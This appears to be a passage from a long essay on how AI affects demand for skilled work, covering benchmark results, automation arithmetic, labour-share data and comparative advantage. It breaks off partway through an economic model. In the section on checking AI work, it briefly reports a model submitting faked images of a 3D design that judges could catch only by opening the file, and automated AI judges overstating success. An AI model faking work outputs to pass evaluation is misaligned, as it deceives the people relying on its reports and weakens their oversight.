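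The average project took the professional 28.9 hours and cost $633, or about $22 an hour. That is half the median pay in American occupations that typically need a bachelor's degree, so the index mostly covers lower-paid skilled work. AI isn't always much cheaper. Half of the projects had cost $200 or less when professionals did them. In tests in July 2026, Claude Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

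The index leaves out work that involves talking to the client, such as tutoring, or working in a team, such as project management. It also leaves out back-end development, the part of software that users don't see, because the judges could not easily evaluate it. Every project starts with complete written instructions, so someone has already worked out what the client needs. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) concludes that even a high score would not mean AI could do a whole digital profession. But each project counts as a pass or a fail, and a failed attempt may still save a professional several hours.

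OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October, AI agents inside the company finished, without human help, 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved watching a model's training for problems, but at only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

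The 46 percent covers only tasks that researchers chose to hand over, not all research work. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate. If they learned to pick tasks that suit the agents, the agents would succeed more often even without improving.

Anthropic tried to measure AI's share of all its research and development. Claude led 26 percent of this work in August, up from under 1 percent in February, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Claude led a task if it completed most of it from a broad request while a person supervised.

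These are AI companies, whose staff know the tools unusually well. The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and held them to the standard it expects of its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models scored 65 percent on average. Work that meets two-thirds of the requirements still needs someone to notice what is missing and finish it.

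### The arithmetic of partial automation

Suppose AI takes over a share *s* of a worker's hours. The worker can then produce the same output in the remaining time, 1 − *s*, so output per worker grows by this factor:

1/(1 − *s*)

If coding takes up 30 percent of a developer's hours and AI does all of it, output per developer rises by at most 43 percent (1/0.7 = 1.43). Faster or better AI coding can't raise it further, because the developer still has to do the other 70 percent of the work. If AI takes over 70 percent of the hours, output per developer rises to 3.3 times its previous level, and a company whose customers want no more software than before needs only 30 of every 100 developers.

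These figures include no time for checking what AI produces. The last column of the table adds checking time, assumed to be a quarter of the time AI saves.

| Share of hours AI takes over | Output per worker, without checking | Staff needed of every 100, without checking | Staff needed of every 100, with checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 times | 70 | 78 |
| 50% | 2 times | 50 | 63 |
| 70% | 3.3 times | 30 | 48 |
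| 90% | 10 times | 10 | 33 |

Each further step of automation raises output per worker by more than the one before. Increasing the share of work hours automated from 30 to 40 percent raises output per worker by 17 percent, while increasing it from 80 to 90 percent doubles it. Checking AI's work also becomes a larger part of the job. When AI takes over 90 percent of the hours, people spend more than twice as long checking its work as doing their own.

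Software development seems to have been near the top of this table until recently. Developers on GitHub who adopted AI tools finished about 30 percent more software, as they would if the tools did 23 percent of the work.

The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI asked 101 people how much of their team they would give up for three months of access to the best agents, and the median answer was 40 percent. If 60 people with agents can do the work of 100 without them, each produces 67 percent more, as if AI had taken over 40 percent of the hours. But the question was hypothetical, and few companies use AI as heavily as OpenAI, where the median researcher used $2,400 worth a day in October.

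Whether employers actually cut staff also depends on how much more customers buy as prices fall.

### Why the remaining tasks can become more valuable

The table treats a job as a pile of hours, so one task can shrink without affecting the others. In many jobs, a mistake in one task ruins the rest. In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart because a rubber seal, an O-ring, failed in cold weather. The economist Michael Kremer named a theory of production after it, and Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb have since applied this theory to automation. In their O-ring model, the quality of a product, Q, is the quality of each task multiplied together:

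Q = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Suppose a financial report involves five tasks, and an analyst gets each one right 90 percent of the time. All five are right in only 59 percent of reports (0.9⁵). If AI takes over four of the tasks and gets each right 99 percent of the time, while the analyst still does the fifth, all five are right in 86 percent of reports.

The analyst's remaining task is now a bottleneck. Before AI, getting it right 99 percent of the time instead of 90 would have produced 5.9 more sound reports per 100. Now it would produce 8.6 more, so careful work on this task is worth nearly 50 percent more. The analyst also has more time for it. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that partial automation can raise workers' pay.

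Employers also have a reason to keep people on tasks that AI does badly, because the success rates of the tasks multiply. If AI got the fifth task right only half the time, at most half of the reports would be sound, however well it did the other four.

But a valuable task doesn't necessarily employ many people. If the analyst's remaining task takes a tenth of the old hours, one analyst can handle as many reports as ten did before. The other nine keep their jobs only if clients want more reports or pay for much more care with each one.

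The main bottleneck tasks differ in how much time they take. Specifying what to make can take weeks, and AI is still fairly weak at it. The Rundown AI reports that researchers interviewed at OpenAI criticised the research judgement of the company's agents and complained of "AI slop". Integration, or making new work fit what already exists, can also be slow, and may be one reason OpenAI's agents did poorly on the code that runs its models.

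Taking responsibility for work can be much quicker than doing it. Anthropic describes Claude finding, repairing and testing a fault in a broken data pipeline, then asking an engineer whether to deploy the repair. The engineer's approval is essential but might take minutes, whereas the repair would once have taken the engineer hours.

### Jobs that split easily and jobs that don't

Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu distinguish between "weakly bundled" jobs, whose tasks can be split among different people, and "strongly bundled" jobs, whose tasks must all be done by the same person. *Salarymen, specialists, and small businesses*, a post on the economics blog Noahpinion, describes their theory. An employer can easily give AI part of a weakly bundled job. In customer service, for example, AI can answer common questions and pass difficult ones to a person. A lawyer who questions a witness in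 court, by contrast, has to know the evidence thoroughly, which is hard if AI did all the reading.

Garicano, Li and Wu expect weakly bundled jobs to decline once demand becomes inelastic, and strongly bundled jobs to last until AI is extremely good. Their example of a strongly bundled job is radiology. AI can do most of the basic reading of scans, but radiologists do many other things that patients need and are in greater demand than ever.

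Strong bundling prevents AI from replacing a radiologist outright, but hospitals may still need fewer of them. If reading scans takes half of a radiologist's time and AI does it all, each radiologist can treat twice as many patients. A hospital with the same number of patients could manage with half as many radiologists.

Employers can also combine tasks in new ways. Humlum and Vestergaard found that Danish employers responded to AI mainly by reorganising work, and gave staff new tasks such as overseeing AI and building it into the business. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that clients now combine skills in new ways and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. But AI-related projects may be unusually ambitious, so their growth can't show whether freelancers as a whole have more work.

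### Does checking take more time as AI improves?

Noahpinion says that software engineers are now mainly "checkers and maintainers" of code that AI writes. Some engineers replied that this misunderstands their job, because defining and solving problems was always more important than typing code. Many of them now have more code to check, and better AI could reduce or increase the checking.

The Remote Labor Index gives a rough idea of how checking has changed. In 2025, judges took 11.4 minutes on average to decide whether a piece of AI work was acceptable. A client could give every project to AI first and have someone check the result.

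| | Success rate | Checks per accepted project | Checking time per accepted project |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5% | 40 | 7.6 hours |
| November 2026 | 41.3% | 2.4 | 28 minutes |

A typical project takes a professional 11.5 hours. In 2025, checking the AI's work would have used up about two-thirds of the time saved, compared with about 4 percent with the latest model.

The calculation assumes that each check still takes 11.4 minutes, which is probably too optimistic. The judges could compare the work with a professional's version of the same project, which a real client would not have. Many failures in 2025 were also obvious. About 36 percent of the agents' work was incomplete and 18 percent contained corrupted files. 新智元 reports that in 2026 the model GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of a 3D design, which a judge could discover only by opening the design itself. Mazeika and colleagues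 expected judges to disagree more often as AI's work became more complex, which would call for more experienced judges and longer checks.

AI can do some of the checking. In the July tests, a second agent played a demanding client and sent work back until it was satisfactory or the money ran out. The Center for AI Safety, which helps run the index, also tried replacing the human judges with AI. The automated judges had matched people's verdicts on older models, but they overstated GPT-5.5's success rate nearly threefold. A client relying on the automated judges alone would have accepted a lot of bad work.

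The total amount of checking also depends on how much AI produces. In October, agents at OpenAI ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI. Nobody can closely read that much output and also do their own job. That month OpenAI published a large set of mathematical results from an internal model, then withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

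Checking probably takes less time per finished project than it did in 2025, but there is more work to check overall. More checking doesn't necessarily mean more good jobs. Advertisements for cleaning up AI's work have risen by 87 percent, but freelancers say clients offer little pay for it (Southern, 2026, *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says*).

### Whether AI takes the hard tasks or the easy ones

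Pay depends partly on how many people can do the tasks that remain after automation, an idea David Autor and Neil Thompson call the expertise framework. If a machine takes over a job's easy tasks, workers spend more time on the hard ones, so fewer people qualify and those who do earn more. If it takes over the hard tasks, more people can do the job and pay falls.

Autor and Thompson, in *Beyond Job Displacement*, illustrate this with two kinds of clerk who did similar routine work forty years ago.

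| | Computers took over | Change in pay | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | Filing and basic arithmetic | +39% | −32% |
| Inventory clerks | Tracking stock and calculating prices | −13% | +175% |

Computers took over many of the tasks of both accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Accounting clerks kept the difficult problems, such as working out why two sets of records disagreed, while inventory clerks kept mostly physical work, such as counting and stocking shelves. Both jobs had many tasks that computers could do, so an exposure score would have been little help in predicting this difference.

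Neither change increased the amount of skilled work. About a third of accounting clerks' jobs disappeared, and although the remaining jobs paid 39 percent more, the occupation's total pay fell by about 5 percent (1.39 × 0.68 ≈ 0.95). Total pay for inventory clerks more than doubled, but their job came to require less skill. If every occupation in a country followed one of these two paths, the country would need new kinds of expertise to keep its share of skilled jobs from falling.

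Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 American occupations between 1980 and 2018. They measured expertise by how specialised the words in task descriptions were. A large increase in an occupation's expertise (one standard deviation) went with an 18 percent rise in pay and with lower employment. This measure is imperfect because some difficult work, such as calming an angry client, can be described in ordinary words.

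They also found that the number of tasks in a job has a separate effect. When an occupation loses tasks, employers need less work from it, so pay and employment both fall. AI can take away tasks and lower the expertise a job requires at the same time, in which case pay should fall but employment could rise or fall.

AI mostly takes over the easy tasks of senior software engineers, such as writing standard code and routine debugging. Autor and Thompson expect these engineers' pay to rise as they spend more time on design and complex problems. For junior engineers, AI takes over the expert task, which was writing working code. Autor and Thompson expect starting pay to fall and employment possibly to grow, as people with less technical skill enter the field.

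For junior engineers, the loss of tasks to AI seems so far to have outweighed easier entry into the field. Companies that bought GitHub Copilot hired fewer junior engineers, though starting pay in occupations exposed to AI has not clearly fallen. The figures may miss some new entrants, because statisticians don't count people who make software for their own business as programmers.

**Medical diagnosis.** Diagnosis, the analysis of symptoms and test results, is among a doctor's most expert tasks. If AI can do it well, Autor and Thompson expect doctors to earn less, and nurse practitioners and physician assistants to earn more as they take on cases that only doctors used to handle. Patients in rural areas with few specialists could benefit most. Because nurse practitioners already have long training, the work would spread to more people and remain skilled. But the law often restricts who may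 diagnose, a protection programmers lack, and Autor and Thompson expect doctors' organisations to resist a change.

Freelancers show what can happen without such protection. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang followed 49,610 freelancers on Upwork from January 2021 to March 2026. After ChatGPT's release, demand fell by about 7 percent in the fields most exposed to AI, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026). Education, work history and client ratings became about 7.8 percent less useful for predicting whom clients would hire, while the hourly rate became more useful. Clients seem to think AI has narrowed the gap between a good freelancer and an average one, so they choose the cheaper one. These changes are modest, and Upwork's clients buy separate projects, whereas most employees' tasks are harder to separate from the rest of their jobs.

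### How long the remaining tasks will last

Some tasks stay with people only until AI improves. For a short period in chess and Go, a person and a computer working together could beat either one alone. Then computers became so good that the person no longer helped. Autor and Thompson think the same may be happening in customer service.

Progress on the Remote Labor Index has sped up. The best score took nine months to rise from 2.5 to 16.1 percent, which it reached in July, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026), and only four more to reach 41.3 percent. Better tools and larger budgets account for some of the gain, and the projects AI still fails may be harder. Even so, AI's near-total failure on the test in 2025 is now a poor guide to what work people will do in 2027. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the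 abilities AI needs for research are also getting harder to measure, so employers may not know a task is at risk until AI has taken it over.

Checking and specifying already look less secure as work for people than they did. In 2025 many AI agents failed because they could not check their own work or correct their mistakes. Anthropic now describes Claude Fable 5.2 as testing its work as it goes. Researchers were asked about ideas behind OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, and those ideas had come from people, but the company's coding agent helped produce key insights for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas.

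Noahpinion expects companies to hire generalists who keep learning what AI does badly and do that work themselves. Companies could employ many people this way while AI remains unreliable. It would be worse for people who spent years learning one speciality, because what AI does badly may change before they benefit from their training.

Taking responsibility and dealing with clients could remain skilled human work for longer, because better AI doesn't necessarily remove the need for a person. The law can require an engineer to sign a design no matter how good the software is, and some clients will always prefer to talk to a person. But if an engineer spends only 5 percent of the old hours on each design, one engineer can sign twenty times as many in the same time. A rule that requires the engineer to inspect each design thoroughly would therefore protect far more work than one that requires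 only a signature.

Autor and Thompson are highly confident that most adults in 2030 will have jobs not fundamentally different from today's, but less certain about 2040 and 2050. Someone who starts a four-year degree in 2026 will graduate in 2030 and would normally work until the 2070s.

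## Is the economy's total demand for skilled work finite?

Demand for a single product, such as cloth, can run out because people eventually have enough of it. Demand for skilled work as a whole is different, since people can spend the money they save on one product on another. Some people still argue that it is finite. Two of their arguments are weak, because the amount of work in an economy is not fixed and the past century is strong evidence that people won't run out of things to want. Two others are harder to dismiss. AI might supply most of the new things people want, or demand for skill might peak while companies install a new technology and then fall.

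### The lump of labour

The lump-of-labour fallacy is the belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work, so every task a machine takes over leaves less for people. The British economist David Schloss coined the phrase in the early 1890s to criticise workers who held back their output because they thought working faster took jobs from others. Economists now use it mostly against people who fear that automation or immigration must cause unemployment, or who hope to create jobs by making older workers retire early.

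Farming is the usual counterexample to the idea that the amount of work is fixed. It employed 41 percent of American workers in 1900 and 2 percent in 2000. Cheaper food left families with money for other things, such as cars and medical care, and supplying them created jobs for people who no longer farmed. If the amount of work had been fixed, about two-fifths of the workforce would have been idle.

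The history of farming shows that the total amount of work can grow, but not that the new work will be skilled or well paid. Someone could predict that displaced analysts will all find work in shops and warehouses, for example, without committing the lump-of-labour fallacy.

Even if the economy creates new kinds of work, people won't necessarily do it. A tractor could replace a ploughman, but it couldn't do his next job in a car factory or an office. AI is much more versatile, so it may take over some new kinds of work soon after they appear.

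### Keynes's fifteen-hour week

The economist John Maynard Keynes thought that rich countries would eventually need much less work. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), he predicted that living standards in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times higher by 2030. He expected that people would still want some work to do, so he suggested sharing out what remained in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week.

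Keynes based his forecast on a distinction between absolute needs, such as food, which people feel whatever others have, and relative needs, which they feel only because they want to be better off than others. He accepted that relative needs might be insatiable, but thought people could soon satisfy their absolute needs and would then prefer to spend their energy on something other than making money.

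Keynes was right about growth, but Americans have used most of the gain to buy more rather than work less. American output per person is now about seven times its level around 1930, while the average worker's hours have fallen from roughly 2,300 a year in the late 1920s, or 44 a week, to about 1,800, or 35 a week. Today's workers could produce the output per person of 1930 in about five hours a week. In fifteen hours they could produce three times as much, roughly the American level of the 1970s.

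One reason is that absolute needs grew too. Nobody in 1930 could want a hip replacement or a course of antibiotics, because neither was available. Relative needs also take up a lot of income, for example when families outbid one another for houses near good schools.

Long hours are imperfect evidence that people want more things. Few employers offer a fifteen-hour week in a skilled job, and income gains have been shared unequally, so a family whose income has barely risen may work long hours just to pay the rent. But people with several times the average income spend far more than average, so the average household is probably far from having all it wants.

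Even if wants never run out, new work may appear too slowly. In the same essay, Keynes warned of "technological unemployment", which happens when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. He expected this to be a passing phase. But if AI took over skilled tasks within a few years and new skilled work took twenty years to appear, the phase could last for half of someone's career.

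### When AI meets the new wants

People could also want ever more and still pay less for skilled work in total, if AI supplied most of the additional things they bought. The total paid to skilled workers, their wage bill, equals the economy's income times the share of it that goes to them:

skilled wage bill = total income × skilled workers' share

Suppose an economy has an income of $100 billion, of which skilled workers receive 40 percent, or $40 billion. AI then raises total income to $150 billion, but skilled workers' share falls to 20 percent, or $30 billion. Skilled workers' total pay has fallen by a quarter even though the economy has grown. That means either a quarter fewer skilled jobs at the same pay or the same number of jobs at an average of a quarter less pay.

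The table shows how far the share could fall from 40 percent before the skilled wage bill began to shrink.

| Growth in total income | Lowest share that keeps the wage bill at $40 billion |
|---|---|
| 25% | 32% |
| 50% | 27% |
| 100% | 20% |
| 200% | 13% |

If labor's share of income halves, the economy has to double to keep total wages the same. That takes 35 years at 2 percent annual growth and about seven years at 10 percent. A slow fall in the share is therefore much less harmful than a fast one.

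Demand for skilled work also depends on how people spend the money that automation saves them. Someone who saves $1,000 on legal fees and spends it on physiotherapy creates work for a skilled person. If they spend it on an AI tutor, most of the money goes to an AI company, which spends much of it on chips and electricity. Those industries employ some skilled people too, but perhaps far fewer per dollar than a clinic does.

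### Leontief's horses

In the early 1980s the Nobel Prize-winning economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to horses. Railways at first increased the demand for horses in nineteenth-century America, because horses had to carry people and goods to and from the stations. Then cars and tractors took over nearly everything horses did. The number of horses and mules in the country fell from more than 20 million in the early twentieth century to about 3 million by 1960, even though the economy had grown enormously and people wanted more transport than ever.

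A horse was worth keeping only while its work was worth more than its feed and stabling. Once a tractor could do the same work for less than the cost of that upkeep, the horse was no longer worth keeping, however much the demand for ploughing grew.

Economists usually answer the comparison with horses by pointing out that people can learn many more kinds of work. A horse replaced by a tractor could not learn to repair tractors, but the farmer's son could. This was a good answer for most of the twentieth century, but it is weaker now that AI is also learning new tasks, in some cases faster than people can retrain.

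Another reply is that people, unlike horses, are customers as well as workers. They can choose to pay for a human teacher or musician even if a machine is cheaper. But they need an income to do so, and if most income went to the owners of AI, demand for human work would depend on what those owners liked to buy.

Unlike horses, people can also vote and own property. A government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, or give every citizen shares in them. Either policy would protect people from the fate of horses replaced by engines, but wouldn't give anyone skilled work. Even if AI could do everything better than people, comparative advantage might leave them with work, though not necessarily at good pay.

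### The share of income that goes to workers

If AI were already meeting most new wants, labour's share of income should be falling, and in the United States it is. Gross domestic income is everything that people and companies earn from production in the country, including profits. Wages and benefits made up 49.6 percent of it in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). Workers will probably receive less than half of it in 2026 as a whole, for the first time since records began in 1929.

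Other measures give a higher figure but also show a decline. Federal Reserve official Michael Barr puts workers' share of national income at 52.8 percent in the second quarter, also a record low, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). Garga and Olivei (2026) explain in *Market Power, Technological Change, and the Post-pandemic Labor Share Decline* that economists have to make choices such as how much of a self-employed person's income to count as pay and how to account for equipment wearing out. The share has fallen since the pandemic whichever method is used.

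AI can't have started the longer decline in labour's share. By Barr's measure, the share stayed between 60 and 65 percent after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001, two decades before generative AI. Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (2026) lists factory robots, weaker unions and offshoring as likely causes. If labour's share returned to its 1980 level, Americans' pay would rise by $2 trillion a year, or about $12,000 for each employed person.

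The cause of the recent fall is less clear. Garga and Olivei, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, tested whether technology or companies' market power (their ability to charge high prices because they face little competition) could explain it. They found some role for technology and less evidence that market power had grown independently. But technology can also give companies market power, and it includes much more than AI.

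*The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, reached the less dramatic conclusion that the labour share has moved much as it did around earlier recessions. Before 2000, it typically jumped in a recession, fell during the recovery and rose again late in the expansion. Since the pandemic it has jumped and fallen but not risen again, and it is now 1.6 percentage points below its pre-pandemic level. The late rise didn't come after either of the previous two recessions, so it may not come this time.

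The same researchers found that the whole decline happened within industries. None of it came from spending moving from industries that depend on people's time, such as health care, to industries that rely more on machines. Declines within industries are what we would expect if companies everywhere were replacing workers with AI, but the declines after the previous two recessions also happened within industries, without generative AI.

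Economists quoted in the press disagree about how much AI has contributed. Gregory Daco of the consulting firm EY-Parthenon says that recent productivity gains predate AI (Roytburg, 2026, *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*). Economists quoted by S&P Global (2026) say that AI has let companies delay hiring, and that the returns on their huge investments in data centres go largely to shareholders.

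The labour share also includes everyone's pay, so it can't show whether skilled workers in particular are losing ground. And the decline so far is much smaller than in the example above, where skilled workers' share halved. A fall from 60 to 52.8 percent reduces workers' total income only if the economy grows by less than 14 percent. The American economy has grown by well over half since 2001, so workers' total income has risen, though more slowly than profits.

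### The Great Reversal

Demand for skill could also peak once companies have finished adopting a new technology, even if people's wants keep growing. Beaudry, Green and Sand (2016) argue in *The Great Reversal in the Demand for Skill and Cognitive Tasks* that this happened in the United States around 2000, because companies needed many skilled people to install computers and reorganise work around them, but fewer to keep the new systems running.

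Their model treats skilled work as a kind of construction. Managers, professionals and technical workers, whose jobs consist mainly of what economists call cognitive tasks, build up a stock of systems and ways of working, Ω. Each year a fraction of this stock, δ, wears out or becomes obsolete. If L is the amount of skilled work that companies buy in a year, then:

change in Ω = L − δΩ

When companies have all the systems they want, the stock of systems, Ω, stops changing, and they need only enough skilled work to replace what wears out, so L = δΩ. When a new technology makes a larger stock worth having, companies hire extra people to build it and need fewer once it is built.

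Suppose an economy has 1,000 systems, a tenth of them wear out each year, and one skilled worker can build one system a year. A new technology makes it worth having 2,000 systems, and companies take five years to build the extra thousand.

| | Systems at start of year | Replaced | Added | Skilled workers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new technology | 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| First year of building | 1,000 | 100 | 200 | 300 |
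| Fifth year of building | 1,800 | 180 | 200 | 380 |
| After building | 2,000 | 200 | 0 | 200 |

The economy ends up with twice as many skilled jobs as before, but 180 fewer than at the peak. People who chose their degrees during the boom may graduate just after it ends. If only 1 percent of systems wore out each year, almost all of the new jobs would be temporary.

In the model, graduates who can't find skilled work take clerical or service jobs, pushing people without degrees into less skilled jobs or out of work. The new systems also replace routine clerical and production work throughout, which further hurts less educated workers. Average wages may hardly fall, because the people who stop working are mostly the lowest paid.

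Beaudry and colleagues tested this account with American survey data from 1980 to 2013. The share of people aged 25 to 54 in managerial, professional and technical jobs grew strongly until 2000, then levelled off. Education levels kept rising, so the number of people suited to these jobs kept growing at about the same rate. They reason that demand must have fallen, because supply grew and employment didn't.

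Graduates moved down the job ladder in the 2000s. Among those aged 25 to 34, the share in cognitive jobs rose by 3.3 percentage points in the 1990s and fell by 3.1 points in the 2000s. New graduates' chances of starting in a management or professional job rose by over 10 points between the early 1990s and 2000, but the whole gain had disappeared by 2010. Slow wage growth is consistent with this shift. Real wages in cognitive jobs grew by about 6 percent between 2000 and 2010, but by only about 2 percent after adjusting for changes in workers' age, education and sex.

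There is also some evidence that the end of a building phase was responsible. Investment in computers and other information technology rose for decades as a share of the economy, then fell sharply after 2000, while investment in software levelled off. The share of young graduates working in business services, which includes computer consulting, followed the same pattern, rising from 17 percent in 1990 to about 30 percent in 2000 and falling to about 24 percent by the end of the 2000s.

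Beaudry and colleagues also compared 231 American cities. Those where managerial, professional and technical jobs had grown most in the 1990s tended to have larger falls in employment after 2000, as the model predicts. But this earlier growth accounts for only 7 percent of the differences in employment changes between cities, so other influences must have mattered a lot.

Trade is one possible explanation for why graduates lost ground. American manufacturing jobs disappeared faster after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Beaudry and colleagues reply that graduates lost ground in all sorts of industries, and that cheap Chinese goods would hardly reduce demand for managers. They accept that some skilled work may have gone to India. They also considered whether employers had begun to want postgraduates instead of people with only a bachelor's degree, but found a similar rise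 and fall for both.

A long economic slump is harder to rule out. The year 2000 was the peak of the internet boom, so almost any measure of skilled hiring would look worse afterwards. The downgrading of graduates began before the 2008 financial crisis, which suggests that crisis wasn't the only cause, but Beaudry and colleagues concede that they can't rule out a general downturn with some other cause.

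Their measure of supply is another weakness, because it assumes that a person with a degree in 2010 was as well suited to cognitive work as a similar person with a degree in 1980. If colleges admitted less able students as they expanded, the supply of suitable people grew more slowly than this measure implies, and demand may have stalled rather than fallen.

Managerial and professional employment both grew between 2019 and 2026, so demand for skilled work did not reach a permanent ceiling around 2000. Beaudry and colleagues expected demand to stay weak until a new technological revolution, and AI may be that revolution. If so, some of today's skilled jobs consist of putting AI in place, by connecting it to company records and redesigning work around it. Demand for the people who do this could fall once the systems are running, as it did for consultants after 2000.

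AI systems need more upkeep than the office computers of the 1990s because developers replace AI models every few months, which quickly makes the systems built around them obsolete. But AI can also do some of that upkeep and much of the building, so the peak in skilled hiring may be both lower and shorter than it was for office computers.

### Job titles that did not exist in 1940

The best evidence that economies create new uses for skill comes from the US census. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) estimates that about 60 percent of American workers in 2018 had jobs whose titles were not on the census's 1940 list of occupations. Among professionals, the group that added the most workers, the figure was 74 percent.

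The census asks people to describe their job in their own words, and its staff match the answers to a list of about 30,000 titles. The staff can add a title when they keep finding a job that isn't on the list. They added "airplane designer" by 1950, "mental-health counselor" by 1970 and "cybersecurity analyst" by 2018. Autor and colleagues compared successive editions of the list and left out new titles that only reworded old ones.

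The 60 percent is an approximation, because the census doesn't record how many people hold each title. If half of an occupation's titles are new, the researchers assume that half of its workers hold them. They checked this method against the original answers to the 1940 census. Occupations with more new titles did have more people in new jobs, but the differences between occupations were smaller than the method implies.

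Many of the new titles are also specialised versions of older jobs. A solar electrician, for example, still needs most of an electrician's ordinary skills. This is reassuring for workers who can build on what they know, but it means most of the 60 percent were not wholly new kinds of work.

Since 1980 the economy has kept creating jobs for workers with and without degrees, but most of the new skilled work has gone to graduates. Between 1940 and 1980 much of the new work was in factories and offices, at middling pay. Since then it has been mostly in well-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, in low-paid services. Graduates who would once have taken new middle-skill jobs have moved into new professional ones. Among workers without a degree, most of the shift has been into low-paid personal and health services.

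Whether a technology creates new work depends on what it does. Autor and colleagues compared the text of American patents with job descriptions. Inventions that improved or extended what an occupation produces, such as better solar panels, led to new job titles and more employment, while those that did workers' tasks for them created no new titles and reduced employment. The losses from the second kind seem to have grown since 1980, while the gains from the first have not. The researchers warn that their measures are too crude to be certain of this.

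New work has also arrived slowly. New job titles need to replace only a little over 1 percent of the remaining old jobs each year for 60 percent of jobs to be new after 78 years. If employers adopted AI anywhere near as fast as it has improved on the Remote Labor Index, new kinds of work would have to appear many times faster than in the twentieth century to keep up.

### What stays scarce

The journalist Ezra Klein argued in 2026 that AI moves scarcity to whatever AI cannot supply. If reports and designs become almost free, people will pay more for something else, and they may need other people to provide it.

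Suppose, for example, that an economy has 100 workers who all earn the same. Sixty produce goods and 40 provide personal services, such as nursing and teaching. AI then doubles what each goods worker can make, and the price of goods halves. If people buy only 20 percent more goods, 36 workers can make them all. People now spend 36 percent of their income on goods instead of 60, which leaves 64 percent for services. The 24 workers no longer needed to make goods can move into services, where employment rises from 40 to 64.

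Weak demand for goods therefore creates jobs elsewhere in this economy. But this depends on whether services still need people, whether displaced workers can provide those services, and who receives the savings. If companies kept the price of goods high, their owners would get the extra money and might spend it on land or more computers instead of services.

Scarcity by itself doesn't guarantee anyone a job. A house by the sea can become more expensive without creating any more jobs. When people want human company or attention, almost anyone may be able to provide it, as in a crossing guard's job. An economy in which AI supplied the expertise and people supplied the company could have plenty of work, most of it badly paid.

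Health care and education are more promising, because they take a lot of labor and many of their jobs need long training. An aging population needs more care, and parents rarely think their children's schooling is good enough. But if AI took over diagnosis and lesson planning, spending on health care and education could grow while more of the jobs went to carers and classroom assistants, which need less training.

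## Would people keep skilled jobs if AI could do almost all of them?

If AI could do almost every skilled job, people would probably still have work, because computing power is limited and some customers would rather deal with a person. It is much less certain that this work would need long training or pay enough to live on. Economists' predictions range from higher average wages than before AI to wages too low to buy food, mostly because economists make different assumptions about what stays scarce.

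### Why the better worker doesn't do everything

Comparative advantage is the principle that a worker can be worth hiring for a task that someone or something else does better, if the better performer's time is scarce and worth more on other tasks. An investor who types faster than any secretary will still hire one, because the investor earns far more from an hour of making deals than they would save by doing an hour of typing. The economics writer Noah Smith (2024) argued in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that this principle could preserve well-paid work even if AI became better than people at everything.

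Smith's blog, Noahpinion, gives an example with made-up numbers. A certain amount of computing power can either provide a medical appointment worth $1,000 or do electrical engineering worth $2,000. A human doctor's appointment is worth only $200. If the AI sees the patient, the economy gains $1,000 of medicine but gives up $2,000 of engineering. If the AI does the engineering and the doctor sees the patient, the economy gets $2,200, so the doctor keeps the job even though the AI is better at it.

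This works only while there is too little computing for AI to do both jobs. Critics told Smith that computing would become so cheap that nobody would have to choose between them. Smith replied that a richer society would also want more from AI, so using it for a less valuable job would always mean giving up a more valuable one. When he reposted the essay in 2026, he stressed that he had claimed only that good jobs were possible. They would depend on limits that apply to AI but not to people, such as restrictions on the land and energy that data centres may use.

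### The ceiling on pay

Even if people keep their jobs, employers won't keep paying them more than AI would cost for the same work. Suppose AI needs $40 of computing to do what an accountant does in an hour. The accountant can then earn at most $40 an hour, or $80,000 for a year of 2,000 hours. If the computing cost falls tenfold, those limits fall to $4 an hour and $8,000 a year. The job could still exist and need the same training, but few people would train for it at that pay, and paying so little would be illegal in a country with a minimum wage above $4 an hour.

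The blog post *Why I’m Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* (2026) makes this objection more generally. Comparative advantage implies that some human work will stay useful, but it doesn't determine how many jobs there will be, what they will pay or who will receive the gains from AI.

The ceiling depends on the price of computing and on how much computing the work requires. Smith is right that the price can rise. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel noted in June 2026 that renting an H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia, cost more than it had three years earlier, even though better chips had since come out. Smarter models had made each chip more useful. But if the rent on a chip doubles and AI comes to need only a hundredth of the chip time to prepare a tax return, the ceiling on a tax preparer's pay still falls by 98 percent.

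### Restrepo's model

The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, modelled an economy in which AI can do every kind of work that people do. Restrepo also sits on an economic advisory council at Anthropic. For each kind of work, the amount done, X, depends on the hours people put in, L, and the computing power used, Q:

X = L + Q/α

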